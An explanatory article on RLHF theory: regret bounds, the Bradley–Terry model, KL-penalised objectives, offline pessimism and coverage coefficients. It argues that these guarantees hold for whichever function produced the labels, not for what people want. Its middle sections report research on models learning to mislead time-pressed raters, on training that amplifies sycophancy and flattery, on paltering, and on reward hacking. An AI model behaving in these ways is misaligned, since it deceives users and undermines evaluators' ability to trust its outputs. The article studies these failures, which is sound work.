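# What RLHF regret and convergence theorems guarantee when the reference reward is a model

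## Background: preference training and the meaning of a regret bound

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA 2 were all trained this way.

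Theoretical work on preference training usually proves a regret bound, which guarantees that after a given number of comparisons, the trained model falls short of the best possible model by no more than some small amount. Both models are judged by a function that gives every answer a score. Whether the bound is also a guarantee about what people want depends on where that function comes from. In many of the experiments that accompany the theorems, the function is another trained model.

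### How the training runs

A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response a by sampling words at random, so it can give many responses to the same prompt. Theorists therefore treat the model as a policy π, a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Preference training starts from a policy π0, which developers have already trained on ordinary text and usually on demonstrations of good answers.

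Developers then collect comparisons by drawing prompts, generating at least two responses to each, and asking annotators which one is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Developers collect judgements in this form because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

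A label of this kind records who won and nothing about the margin. To get from a pile of labels to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose, and most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r*(x, a) is the reference reward, the assumed true score of response a. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding five points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the absolute level of r* cannot be determined from comparisons.

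Nobody observes r* directly, so developers estimate it by maximum likelihood. The learned reward, r̂, is the candidate reward function that makes the labels they collected most probable. In practice, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. If the score is a weighted sum of the model's internal features, the fit is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

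The last step changes the policy to increase r̂. Because r̂ is only an estimate, maximizing it without restraint may push the policy towards responses that r̂ scores too highly. Developers therefore penalize the policy for moving away from π0, in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π0), which is the average of log(π(a | x)/π0(a | x)) over the responses that π gives. The penalty is zero when the policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π0 rarely gives.

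### The objective and its solution

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write the goal of the whole procedure as

J(π) = E[r*(x, a)] − η·KL(π‖π0)

with both terms averaged over prompts. The number η > 0 sets the price of leaving π0. (Other papers call it β or τ, and some use η for its inverse, so that a large η means a weak penalty. It is worth checking before comparing two bounds.) The formula contains r*, which developers do not have, so the optimiser works on the same expression with r̂ in its place.

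If the policy can take any form, the maximiser has a closed form:

π*(a | x) = π0(a | x)·exp(r*(x, a)/η) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. To see why this is the maximiser, solve the formula for r* and substitute the result into J. For a single prompt the terms collapse to

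J(π) = η·log Z − η·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy and any other policy scores exactly η·KL(π‖π*) lower. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to the two-stage method, inverts the formula for π*. It treats η·log(π/π0) as the reward and fits the policy to the labels in one step, with no separate reward model.

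### One prompt in numbers

Take the question about the South African president, with two possible responses, and suppose that the starting policy gives the right name 40% of the time. Let r* be 1 for the right name and 0 for the wrong one, and let η be 0.5. (The numbers here are invented for illustration.)

The factor is exp(1/0.5), about 7.39, for the right name and 1 for the wrong one. The weights become 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and dividing by their sum gives the right name a probability of 0.831.

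A developer has to estimate the reward gap from labels. Under Bradley–Terry, a true gap of 1 means that about 73 annotators in 100 would choose the right name, but a sample of 100 can easily come out at 65. Maximum likelihood then estimates the gap as log(65/35) = 0.62, and the policy that is optimal for this estimated reward r̂ gives the right name with probability 0.697.

| Policy | Chance of the right name | KL from π0 | J under r* | Shortfall from the best J |
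|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy π0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| Optimal for r̂ (65 of 100 labels) | 0.697 | 0.180 | 0.607 | 0.027 |
| Optimal for r* | 0.831 | 0.394 | 0.634 | 0 |
| Always the right name | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.542 | 0.092 |

In the last row, a policy that never errs scores worse than one that errs 17% of the time, because at this η the penalty for leaving π0 outweighs the reward gained from the extra accuracy. This ranking follows from the objective J, so it also applies to a theorem about J.

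### Regret, sample complexity and "with probability at least 1 − δ"

The last column of the table is regret, also called suboptimality, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy obtained, J(π*) − J(π̂). Some papers leave the penalty out when they compute regret. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) defines both versions and keeps track of the difference, which can be large. Without the penalty, the best policy in the example always gives the right name and has value 1, so the policy that is optimal for J has a regret of 0.169 instead of zero.

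Regret depends on which labels the learner happens to receive, so a bound on it has to allow for an unlucky sample. Hardt and Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), gives a simple example, Hoeffding's inequality. If a coin of unknown bias is tossed n times, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of heads lies within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the coin's true probability of heads.

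For labels on a single pair of responses, with δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.136 at 100 labels and 0.0136 at 10,000. In the example, the estimated reward gap is then between 0.39 and 1.87 at 100 labels, and between 0.93 and 1.07 at 10,000. The regret is at most 0.081 at 100 labels and 0.001 at 10,000. The statement "10,000 labels suffice for regret below 0.001, with probability at least 0.95" is a sample complexity result. The general form is that n labels suffice for regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and the theorem gives a formula for n.

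In Hoeffding's inequality, halving the margin takes four times as many labels, while cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 takes only about 44% more. But δ covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, not the error that arises if annotators do not choose as Bradley–Terry assumes or are the wrong annotators to ask.

Real problems have far too many prompts and responses to estimate each pair separately, so learners choose from a restricted class of candidate functions. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) show in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that if the class is finite and contains the true function, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate (measured as a squared distance between probability distributions) shrinks in proportion to log N/n, where N is the number of candidates and n is the number of labels. Squaring the size of the class therefore only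 doubles the labels needed for the same accuracy. The assumption that the class contains the true function is called realizability, and much of the theory of preference learning depends on it.

### Three meanings of "converges"

Papers on preference training use "converges" to mean at least three different things, so readers can easily mistake a proof of one for a proof of another.

Nika and colleagues analyse a gradient method for the policy stage that converges when rewards are linear in a set of features and policies have a matching exponential form. After t steps, the policy's value is within a constant times exp(−(t − 1))/η of the maximum of the objective built from r̂. In the worked example, such an optimiser would converge to 0.697, and the regret of 0.027 would remain however long it ran, because the error is in the labels.

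Sometimes the estimate r̂ converges to r* as labels accumulate. In the same linear setting, Nika and colleagues find that the part of the regret due to limited labels shrinks as √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of reward features. This requires realizability and data that cover the relevant responses, a condition that later sections discuss. When r* lies outside the class and the best candidate's largest error on any response is ε, their bound for two-stage RLHF includes an extra 2ε that more labels do not remove.

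Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that theoretical studies commonly assume realizability, but that it often fails in practice, for instance when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

The third usage comes from online training, in which developers keep collecting labels on the current model's responses. Xiong and colleagues note that some developers have done this on a roughly weekly cycle. Each round t has its own policy and regret, and the cumulative regret is the sum over T rounds. Theorists want this sum to grow more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

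Suppose the regret in round t were 1/t. After a million rounds the total would be about 14.4 and the average about 0.000014. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) prove a roughly similar result in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cumulative regret of a simple method over T rounds grows only as a power of log T. They extend this result from direct scores to Bradley–Terry comparisons. The average regret also shrinks toward zero if the total grows like √T, but if the total grows in proportion to T, the learner never improves on average.

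Average regret can approach zero even if the final policy is bad, since a learner may do well in most rounds and badly in the last. But a policy chosen uniformly at random from the T policies has expected regret equal to the average. This links the online results to sample complexity. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) contains a conversion of this type, in which on the order of 1/ε² episodes are enough for regret below ε with high probability.

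### Three reward functions

The reference reward r* generates the labels in the theorem and scores the final policy, while the optimiser works on the learned reward r̂. Most readers care about a third function that does not appear in the formulas, the intent reward h, which scores responses by what the people concerned want. It is a modelling device. People disagree, and Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next, so there may be no single function that fits this definition. A symbol for it is still useful, if only for noticing when a proof does not contain it.

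In the example, suppose only 73% of the annotators choose the right response because they are in a hurry and often do not check the name. The people who will use the model care more, and 95% of them would choose it. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap under h is then 3 rather than 1.

Replacing r* with h, while keeping the same penalty, reverses the order of two policies in the table. The policy that is optimal for r* has zero regret under r* but 0.247 under h. The policy that always gives the right name has a regret of 0.092 under r* and 0.002 under h. More labels from the same hurried annotators would not help, because they would only bring r̂ closer to r*.

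RLHF papers describe their goal in terms of people but state their results in terms of a reward function. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes the learner's aim as finding the policy that "best aligns with human values", then models the labels with Bradley–Terry and defines regret over the learner's sequence of policies. Nika and colleagues state explicitly that their measure captures performance with respect to r*. A regret bound always measures regret under some reward function, so interpreting it requires knowing which one.

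## Which function the theorems call the true reward

The theorems assume that r* exists. Xiong and colleagues assume that "there exists a ground-truth reward function" with values between 0 and 1, and that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to it. The proof requires only that the labels came from r*, so nobody has to write r* down or show that it matches a person's wishes.

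*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption for XPO, a training method covered in a later section, but is more explicit about who does the labelling. The preference comes from "a human or AI annotator", and the paper notes that in practice the AI may be a larger and more powerful language model. The same theorem covers both cases.

If a function r reproduces, through the Bradley–Terry formula, how often a labeller (a person, a crowd or a program) chooses a over b for every pair of responses, then r is that labeller's reference reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The regret bound is then a bound under r. The same theorem applies to a different labeller, with a different r*. "Ground truth" here means the source of the labels, whether or not the labels are right.

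### What Bradley–Terry requires of a labeller

Under the formula, odds multiply. If a labeller picks a over b 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. If the same holds for b over c, the odds of a over c must be 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1, which is 88%. This is a much stronger condition than transitivity, which only requires that the labeller pick a over c more often than not. The formula also depends only on the two responses' scores, so the order in which the responses appear and the labeller's opinion of the model that wrote them must make no difference.

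The range of the rewards matters too. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap is 1, so no response can beat another more than 73% of the time. Read literally, that excludes the users in the earlier example, 95% of whom would choose the right name of the president. A wider range solves this, but it has a cost. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and B bounds the size of the weights, Xiong and colleagues define a constant

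γ = 1/(2 + e^(−B) + e^B)

This is the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of B, about 0.2 at B = 1 and 0.007 at B = 5. Where the curve is that flat, a label carries little information about the size of the gap. A hundred labels are hardly enough to distinguish a 99% preference from a 99.9% one, although the gaps are 4.6 and 6.9. Representing a labeller that always makes the same choice would require an infinite gap, which any bound on the rewards rules out.

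### Four candidates for r*

In a theorem, "the true reward" could mean any of four functions. It could be the intent reward h, which represents what people want on reflection, or the function that describes the choices raters make in the time they have. In many experiments it is the score of a reference model. Whenever a proof concerns only the optimiser, the learned reward r̂ serves as the true reward. These functions differ even in ordinary cases.

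| Candidate | A persuasive wrong answer | Raters who disagree | A judge that rewards length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent reward h | Scores it low | May not exist as one function | Counts length only if people want it |
| Raters' actual choices | Favour it if most raters believe it | Mix the groups in proportion to their labels | Show the bias only if raters share it |
| Reference model's scores | Favour it if the model learned from fooled raters | Usually give one score, whoever asks | Favour padding |
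| Learned reward r̂ | Comes to favour it as the labels accumulate | Settles on a compromise that may fit nobody | Favours padding if the judge supplied the labels |

### The persuasive wrong answer

Suppose a question has a right answer and a persuasive wrong one. In this invented example, 60% of raters choose the wrong answer when given three minutes, but only 5% would after an hour of checking. Bradley–Terry fits both groups perfectly, because it can match any probability strictly between 0 and 1 for a single pair. Under the hurried raters' reward, the wrong answer scores 0.41 higher than the right one. Under the intent reward, the right answer scores 2.94 higher.

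Let π0 give each answer half the time and let η be 0.5. The best policy for the raters' reward then gives the wrong answer 69% of the time, and its regret under that reward is zero.

So rater error is a different problem from a Bradley–Terry model that doesn't fit. The Bradley–Terry assumption is that a suitable reward function exists, but rater error can make that function one nobody wants. No test of fit on the labels can detect this error.

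Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that labellers may be unrepresentative or make mistakes for lack of time, attention or care, and give this as one reason for the KL penalty. The penalty only partly protects against these problems. In the example, raising η from 0.5 to 2 lowers the probability of the wrong answer from 69% to 55%, but no value of η lowers it below the 50% at which training started.

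Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general rule. Sycophancy, in their usage, is agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Let p be the share of π0's responses that show some unwanted behaviour, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/η) over the responses with and without it, where r is the reward that training optimises. Then training to the optimum changes the share by

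p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where Z is the same normalising constant as in the formula for the optimal policy. In the example this is 0.25 × (2.25 − 1)/1.625 = 0.19, which is the rise from 50% to 69%. If π0 had given the wrong answer only 1% of the time, training would have raised it to just 2.2%. Optimisation amplifies a behaviour that the starting model already shows, so a model that is confident of the right answer is largely safe from this mechanism.

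Under this formula, comparing average rewards is also not enough to predict what strong optimisation will do. Suppose that every reply correcting the user scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeable replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Corrections then average 0.5 and agreeable replies average 0.3. At η = 10 the share of unwanted, agreeable replies falls. At η = 1 it rises, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare agreeable reply that scores 3.

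Shapira and colleagues also show how a systematic bias among labellers produces such a reward gap under Bradley–Terry and similar models. In their computational experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. They derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from rising, which is a penalty on agreement. Applying it requires a separate indicator of agreement, because the preference labels don't contain one.

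Raters can also judge a response accurately but be wrong about the model's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, use the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and if the car turns out to be clumsy, that preference sends it off the cliff. In their human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount. Under simplifying assumptions (noiseless labels, a small table of states and a mistaken belief at a single state and action), they prove that the loss in return is at most the size of the mistake divided by one minus the discount factor. Such labels depend on the rater's forecast of the model's later behaviour, which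 r*(x, a) doesn't contain.

### Does training make models more convincing than correct?

The case in the example would matter little if training rarely produced it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished three rewards, which correspond closely to three of the four candidates: an oracle reward for correctness, ratings people give under time limits, and the automatic proxy that training optimises.

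"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" reports on one model trained to answer questions about long passages, with two different reward models, and another trained to write programs. Thirty-five hired readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely moved. Among outputs that were wrong both before and after training, the share that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% for question answering with one reward model, from 47% to 70% with the other, and from 30% to 48% for programs.

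There were too few human ratings of the programs to train a reward model, so the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. The proxy's correlation with the human ratings was 0.59, while the correlation for actual correctness was 0.49. The proxy was therefore the better model of the raters, but matching them more closely meant rewarding incorrect programs that passed those two tests.

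Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and experiments behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the ICLR conference's blog track. They concluded that major bugs, which made the setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, may account for a significant portion of the findings. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the online discussion, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen defended the setup as realistic, but a commenter remained unpersuaded. The corrected rerun doesn't settle the other experiments, but the original percentages can't be used to estimate how often RLHF misleads people.

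The same post does not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and later evidence on that claim does not rely on the disputed code. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language became much more frequent: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Satisfaction therefore rose while candour fell, though this doesn't show that anyone who gave a high rating was fooled.

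*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. It also describes 2024 work in which Sharma and colleagues found that human evaluators in an Anthropic dataset were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

Post-training can also make models more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 76,977 people and 19 models in which post-training and prompting increased political persuasiveness far more than model size did. Ordinary preference training may not have this effect, but the study makes it hard to argue that only much larger models could learn to persuade raters.

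The evidence indicates that ordinary raters' choices diverge from their considered intent by favouring agreement and confident presentation. It is uncertain how much a given training run amplifies this divergence, and the best-known attempt to measure the amplification is disputed. For the theorems, the direction of the divergence is what matters, because Xie and colleagues motivate human feedback partly by the hope that people can recognise good work they couldn't produce. Where they can, the raters' reward and h will agree even on difficult tasks.

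### Raters who disagree

Suppose half of the raters check answers carefully and the other half toss a coin. The careful raters' scores fall by 3 from response a to response b, and by 3 again from b to c. The whole group then prefers a to b 73% of the time, b to c 73% and a to c 75%. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two rates imply that the third should be 88%. Each half follows the formula exactly (the coin-tossers have equal scores for everything), but the mixture doesn't. With unlimited labels spread evenly over the three pairs, maximum likelihood predicts 67%, 67% and 80%, none of which matches the group's actual rates.

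Disagreement can also leave a population without a consistent ranking, even when every individual has one. If three equal groups rank the responses a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then two thirds of the population prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. No score can represent this cycle. The closest Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so a policy trained on it stays at π0, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

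A milder problem arises even with a single pair of responses. If 60% of raters strongly prefer a short answer and 40% strongly prefer a long one, the labels look the same as if every rater slightly preferred the short one. The intent reward differs between the two cases, because in the first a good policy would find out which kind of user is asking.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, treat such failures as normal. They distinguish a preference function p*, the probability that people choose one response over another, from a reward r* that measures how good a response is. The usual model is misspecified if p* doesn't depend on reward differences in the assumed way, or if realizability fails. Their theorem splits the expected regret into a term due to the variance of the estimate, a smaller remainder,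 and R(θ̄), where θ̄ is the best-fitting parameter in the misspecified model. The first two terms shrink as labels accumulate, but R(θ̄) does not, and their variance-reducing method doesn't change it.

If p* isn't tied to differences in r*, it is also unclear how anyone could measure R(θ̄), which is a regret under r*. Without some other link between p* and r*, the labels no longer determine r*.

As evidence against Bradley–Terry, Ye, Xiong and colleagues point out that reward models built on it predict held-out human choices only about 70% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the labels themselves are random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then under Bradley–Terry even a predictor that knew r* exactly would be right at most 73% of the time. Low accuracy is therefore compatible with human choices that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, if many of the compared responses have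 similar rewards.

### When the labeller is a model

An experimenter who uses a gold reward model (a trained model whose scores replace human judgement) usually has to turn scores into preference labels. One way is to apply the logistic function σ to the difference between two responses' scores and label the first response as preferred with that probability. These labels satisfy Bradley–Terry by construction, so the experiment can test whether an algorithm recovers the gold score from finite data, but not whether Bradley–Terry describes people.

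The simpler way is to let the higher score win every time. The choice probabilities are then 0 or 1, so the theorems that assume bounded rewards don't apply, even though every choice agrees with the score. Realizability is an open question in both cases.

A judge, meaning a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses, may have no underlying score. One possible sign of this is a cycle, in which the judge picks a over b, b over c and c over a. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four responses to each prompt in every pairing and found cycles in 5–9% of evaluations, with 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It attributes these mainly to random error, which Bradley–Terry allows for. If four responses had exactly equal scores and each pair got one random label, 62.5% of the sets would contain a cycle. A rate of 5–9% in single verdicts is therefore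 no evidence against Bradley–Terry.

A cycle in the probabilities themselves would count against it. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring that in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Instead of taking a single verdict, they used the probability that the judge gave to each choice, averaged over both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo still produced cycles on 4–8% of instructions, most often when the three models it compared were of similar quality, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21–23%. Position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the order, contributed a good deal but was not the only cause. GPT-4-Turbo's overall ranking of models, averaged over all instructions, had no cycles, although win rates still departed from the Bradley–Terry pattern.

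These results suggest that Bradley–Terry is a tolerable approximation for a strong judge and a poor one for a weak judge. But consistency doesn't show that a judge is measuring the right thing. A judge that always chose the longer response would never produce a cycle, but it would be useless. A less extreme judge might score each response by its quality plus 0.01 per word. Bradley–Terry may then hold exactly, with the length bonus included in r*. A hundred words of padding add 1 to the score, so at η = 0.5 the best policy multiplies the odds of the padded version by 7.4 and has zero regret under r*.

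### Guarantees without a reward function

If no score exists, theorists can work with the choice probabilities directly. Ye, Xiong and colleagues replace r* with a general preference oracle, a function P*(x, a, b) that gives the probability that the labeller prefers a to b. These preferences may be cyclic, and they note that the oracle can also describe feedback from an AI such as GPT-4. They still assume realizability, meaning that the class of candidate functions must contain P*.

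Without scores there is no highest-scoring policy, and the target has to change. Ye, Xiong and colleagues set up a game in which one policy tries to win as many comparisons as possible and an opponent tries to beat it, each paying a KL penalty for leaving π0. The target is the Nash equilibrium, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Regret becomes the equilibrium value minus the value that the trained policy achieves against the opponent that is worst for it. For an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ this regret is at most

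4β√(C/n), where β² = 2·log(N/δ)

Here n is the number of labels, N is the number of candidate preference functions, and C is a coverage coefficient that measures how well the data represent the comparisons that matter. The next section explains why C can be very large. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, reaching a regret of 0.05 takes about 215,000 labels.

When the penalty is small enough to ignore, a regret of ε means that the policy wins at least 50% − ε of its comparisons against any rival policy that gives only responses π0 could give. In the example with three groups, the equilibrium is to give a, b and c a third of the time each, which wins half of the comparisons against every opponent. A policy that always gave the same answer would lose two thirds of its comparisons to a policy that always gave one of the others. The equal mixture is a sensible way to resolve a cycle,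 but the guarantee is only about win rates, and each person still gets their least favourite answer a third of the time. Where 60% want short answers and 40% want long ones, the equilibrium without a penalty is to always give short answers.

The wider class of models may also predict labels better. Ye, Xiong and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a general preference model from the same starting point on the same data. On reasoning questions, the general model scored 80.7% against 74.2% with a small base model, and 94.8% against 87.8% with a larger one. The two differed little on other kinds of questions. Intransitive preferences probably don't explain the gain, because in mathematics and coding one answer is usually right and a score that ranks the answers surely exists. The general model may do better because it reads both answers side by side, which could make mistakes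 easier to spot.

None of this prevents the policy from giving the persuasive wrong answer. If 60% of hurried raters choose it over the correct one, then P* is 0.6 in its favour, and the equilibrium without a penalty is to give the wrong answer every time. This policy does win at least half of its comparisons against any rival, as guaranteed, because the hurried raters judge those comparisons.

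## Guarantees from a fixed set of labels

Developers often have one batch of comparisons and no chance to collect more, which theorists call the offline setting. The batch usually holds pairs of responses from the starting policy π0, with one label per pair. Training then moves the policy towards responses that π0 seldom gave, and the labels may contain little information about those. The offline theorems bound how much reward the trained policy can lose as a result.

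### Splitting the regret into three terms

Xiong and colleagues start from an identity. Let π be any policy that one wants to compete with, called the comparator, and let π̂ be the trained policy. Write Ĵ for the objective J with the learned reward r̂ in place of r*. Adding and subtracting r̂ gives

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] + (Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂))

where E_π is the average over prompts and over the responses that π gives. The first term is large if r̂ underrates the comparator's responses, and the second is large if r̂ overrates the responses that the trained policy gives. The third is an optimisation term. If π̂ maximises Ĵ exactly, the algebra from the background section shows that this term equals −η·KL(π‖π̂), so it never adds to the regret. A less than perfect optimiser adds its own shortfall here.

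In the South African president example, 65 of the 100 sampled labels went to the right name, which gave an estimated gap of 0.62 instead of 1. With the wrong name scored at 0 and the best policy as comparator, the three terms are 0.317, −0.266 and −0.024. They add up to 0.027, the regret in the earlier table. The second term is negative because, by chance, this sample gave too low an estimate for the right name.

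The identity holds for any two functions r̂ and r*. Assumptions about the labeller only enter when someone tries to bound the terms.

### Why the second term is the hard one

Ordinary statistics can bound the error of r̂ on the comparator's responses because the comparator doesn't depend on the labels. The trained policy does depend on them, since training picked its responses for their high scores under r̂, and a response can score highly because r̂ overestimates its reward.

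Suppose 1,000 responses are each exactly as good as a standard answer, and annotators compare each one with the standard answer ten times. Each response should win half its comparisons, but by chance about eleven will win at least nine out of ten, which puts their estimated scores at least log 9 ≈ 2.2 above the standard answer. Overestimates and underestimates are equally common across the thousand responses, but a policy optimized for high scores will concentrate on those eleven. Its estimated scores will then be too high by about 2.2 or more, although the typical error across all the responses is much smaller.

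Fresh labels on the trained policy's responses would expose the mistake, but the offline setting rules them out.

### How pessimism removes it

Pessimism means scoring each response low in proportion to the uncertainty about its reward. The argument has five steps.

1. From the labels, compute an estimate r_MLE by maximum likelihood and a margin b(x, a) for each response. Choose the margins so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, r_MLE is within b(x, a) of r* for every response at once.
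2. Train on the lowered reward r̂ = r_MLE − b.
3. Now r̂ is at most r* everywhere, so E_π̂[r̂ − r*] is at most zero. This is true of every policy, so it no longer matters that π̂ depends on the labels.
4. The first term grows, but by a limited amount. The lowered reward can fall short of r* by the estimation error plus the deduction, which is at most 2b(x, a).
5. The third term is still at most zero, because π̂ maximises the objective built from the lowered reward.

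What remains is a regret of at most 2·E_π[b], the average margin on the comparator's responses. The trained policy's own responses have dropped out.

The example shows this if we add one more response, which wins 73% of 10,000 comparisons with the standard answer. Hoeffding's inequality, with δ = 0.05 shared among all 1,001 responses, gives a margin on the win rate of 0.73 at ten labels and 0.023 at 10,000. Even a response that won all ten of its comparisons then has a guaranteed win rate of only 0.27, or a score of −0.98. The well-tested response scores 0.89, so the policy moves towards it. The policy would also pass over a truly excellent response that had only ten labels.

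### Xiong and colleagues' theorem, symbol by symbol

The theorem applies this argument to rewards that are linear in a set of features. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β·E_π‖φ(x, a) − ν‖_{Σ⁻¹} − η·KL(π‖π̂)

- J is the penalised objective from the background section, evaluated with the labeller's reward r*.
- π is the comparator. It can be any policy in the class, including the best one.
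- φ(x, a) is a list of d numbers describing a response, and r*(x, a) is a weighted sum of them.
- ν is a baseline, usually the average features of the starting policy's responses. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so uncertainty has to be relative to something.
- Σ is the feature covariance. It adds up, over all labelled pairs, the outer product of the difference between the two responses' features, plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix.
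- ‖v‖_{Σ⁻¹} is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which is large when few labelled pairs differed in the direction v.
- β is the confidence width, which bounds how far the estimated weights can be from the true ones. It is a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²), where B and γ are the weight bound and the logistic slope from the previous section.

Suppose the two responses in each of 10,000 labelled pairs differ by 1 in one feature and not at all in a second. With λ = 1, a response one unit from the baseline has an uncertainty of 0.01 if it differs only in the first feature and 1 if it differs only in the second.

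The multiplier β can be large. With 100 features, δ = 0.05 and the theorem's unstated constant set to 1, β is about 52 when B = 1 and about 1,500 when B = 5. Guaranteeing a regret of 0.1 in the well-covered direction then takes about a million labels when B = 1 and over 900 million when B = 5. Most of the increase comes from γ. These are worst-case figures, and actual regret may be far lower.

Xiong and colleagues also analyse a version that penalises uncertainty in the policy's average features rather than in each response. Its bound is 2β times the distance between the comparator's average features and ν, again measured with Σ⁻¹. If ν is the average for the starting policy π0, and π0 is also the comparator, the distance is zero. So with high probability the trained policy is at least as good as π0 under r*, however poor the data.

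The response-by-response version is easier to use, because developers can feed the lowered reward to a standard optimiser or build it into DPO as a margin for each pair. But the margin has no closed formula for neural networks, and Xiong and colleagues call estimating it an open problem. One common substitute is to train five reward models and subtract the variance of their scores. The theorem doesn't cover this substitute, because if all five models share a mistake, their scores agree and the deduction is small.

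### Coverage coefficients

How well do the labels represent a given policy? One measure that doesn't depend on features is the coverage coefficient

C^π = E_π[π(a | x)/π0(a | x)]

which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of how many times more likely the policy is to give them than π0 was. For π0 itself it is 1. In the example of the president, where π0 gives the right name 40% of the time, the policy that always gives the right name has a coefficient of 1/0.4 = 2.5. Had π0 given the right name once in a million tries, the coefficient would have been a million.

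The coefficient relates error on π0's responses to error on another policy's. If the root-mean-square error of r̂ on reward gaps is ε under π0, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under π is at most about √(C^π)·ε. More labels reduce ε, but a larger C^π requires a smaller ε for the same bound, so the number of labels needed grows in proportion to C^π.

For language models, C^π can be enormous. The KL divergence from π0 is the average of the log ratio, which is never more than the log of the average ratio, so KL(π‖π0) ≤ log C^π. Xiong and colleagues, citing a 2022 training project for Claude, note that the divergence from the initial model can exceed 25 during RLHF training. C^π is then at least e²⁵, or about 72 billion, and no realistic number of labels can compensate for a coefficient that large.

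If the reward is linear in the chosen features, the data need only cover the average difference in features between the comparator and the baseline. Xiong and colleagues show that the uncertainty then shrinks as √(d/n), even if π0 almost never gave the comparator's exact responses. This requires the linearity to hold even for responses that nobody has labelled.

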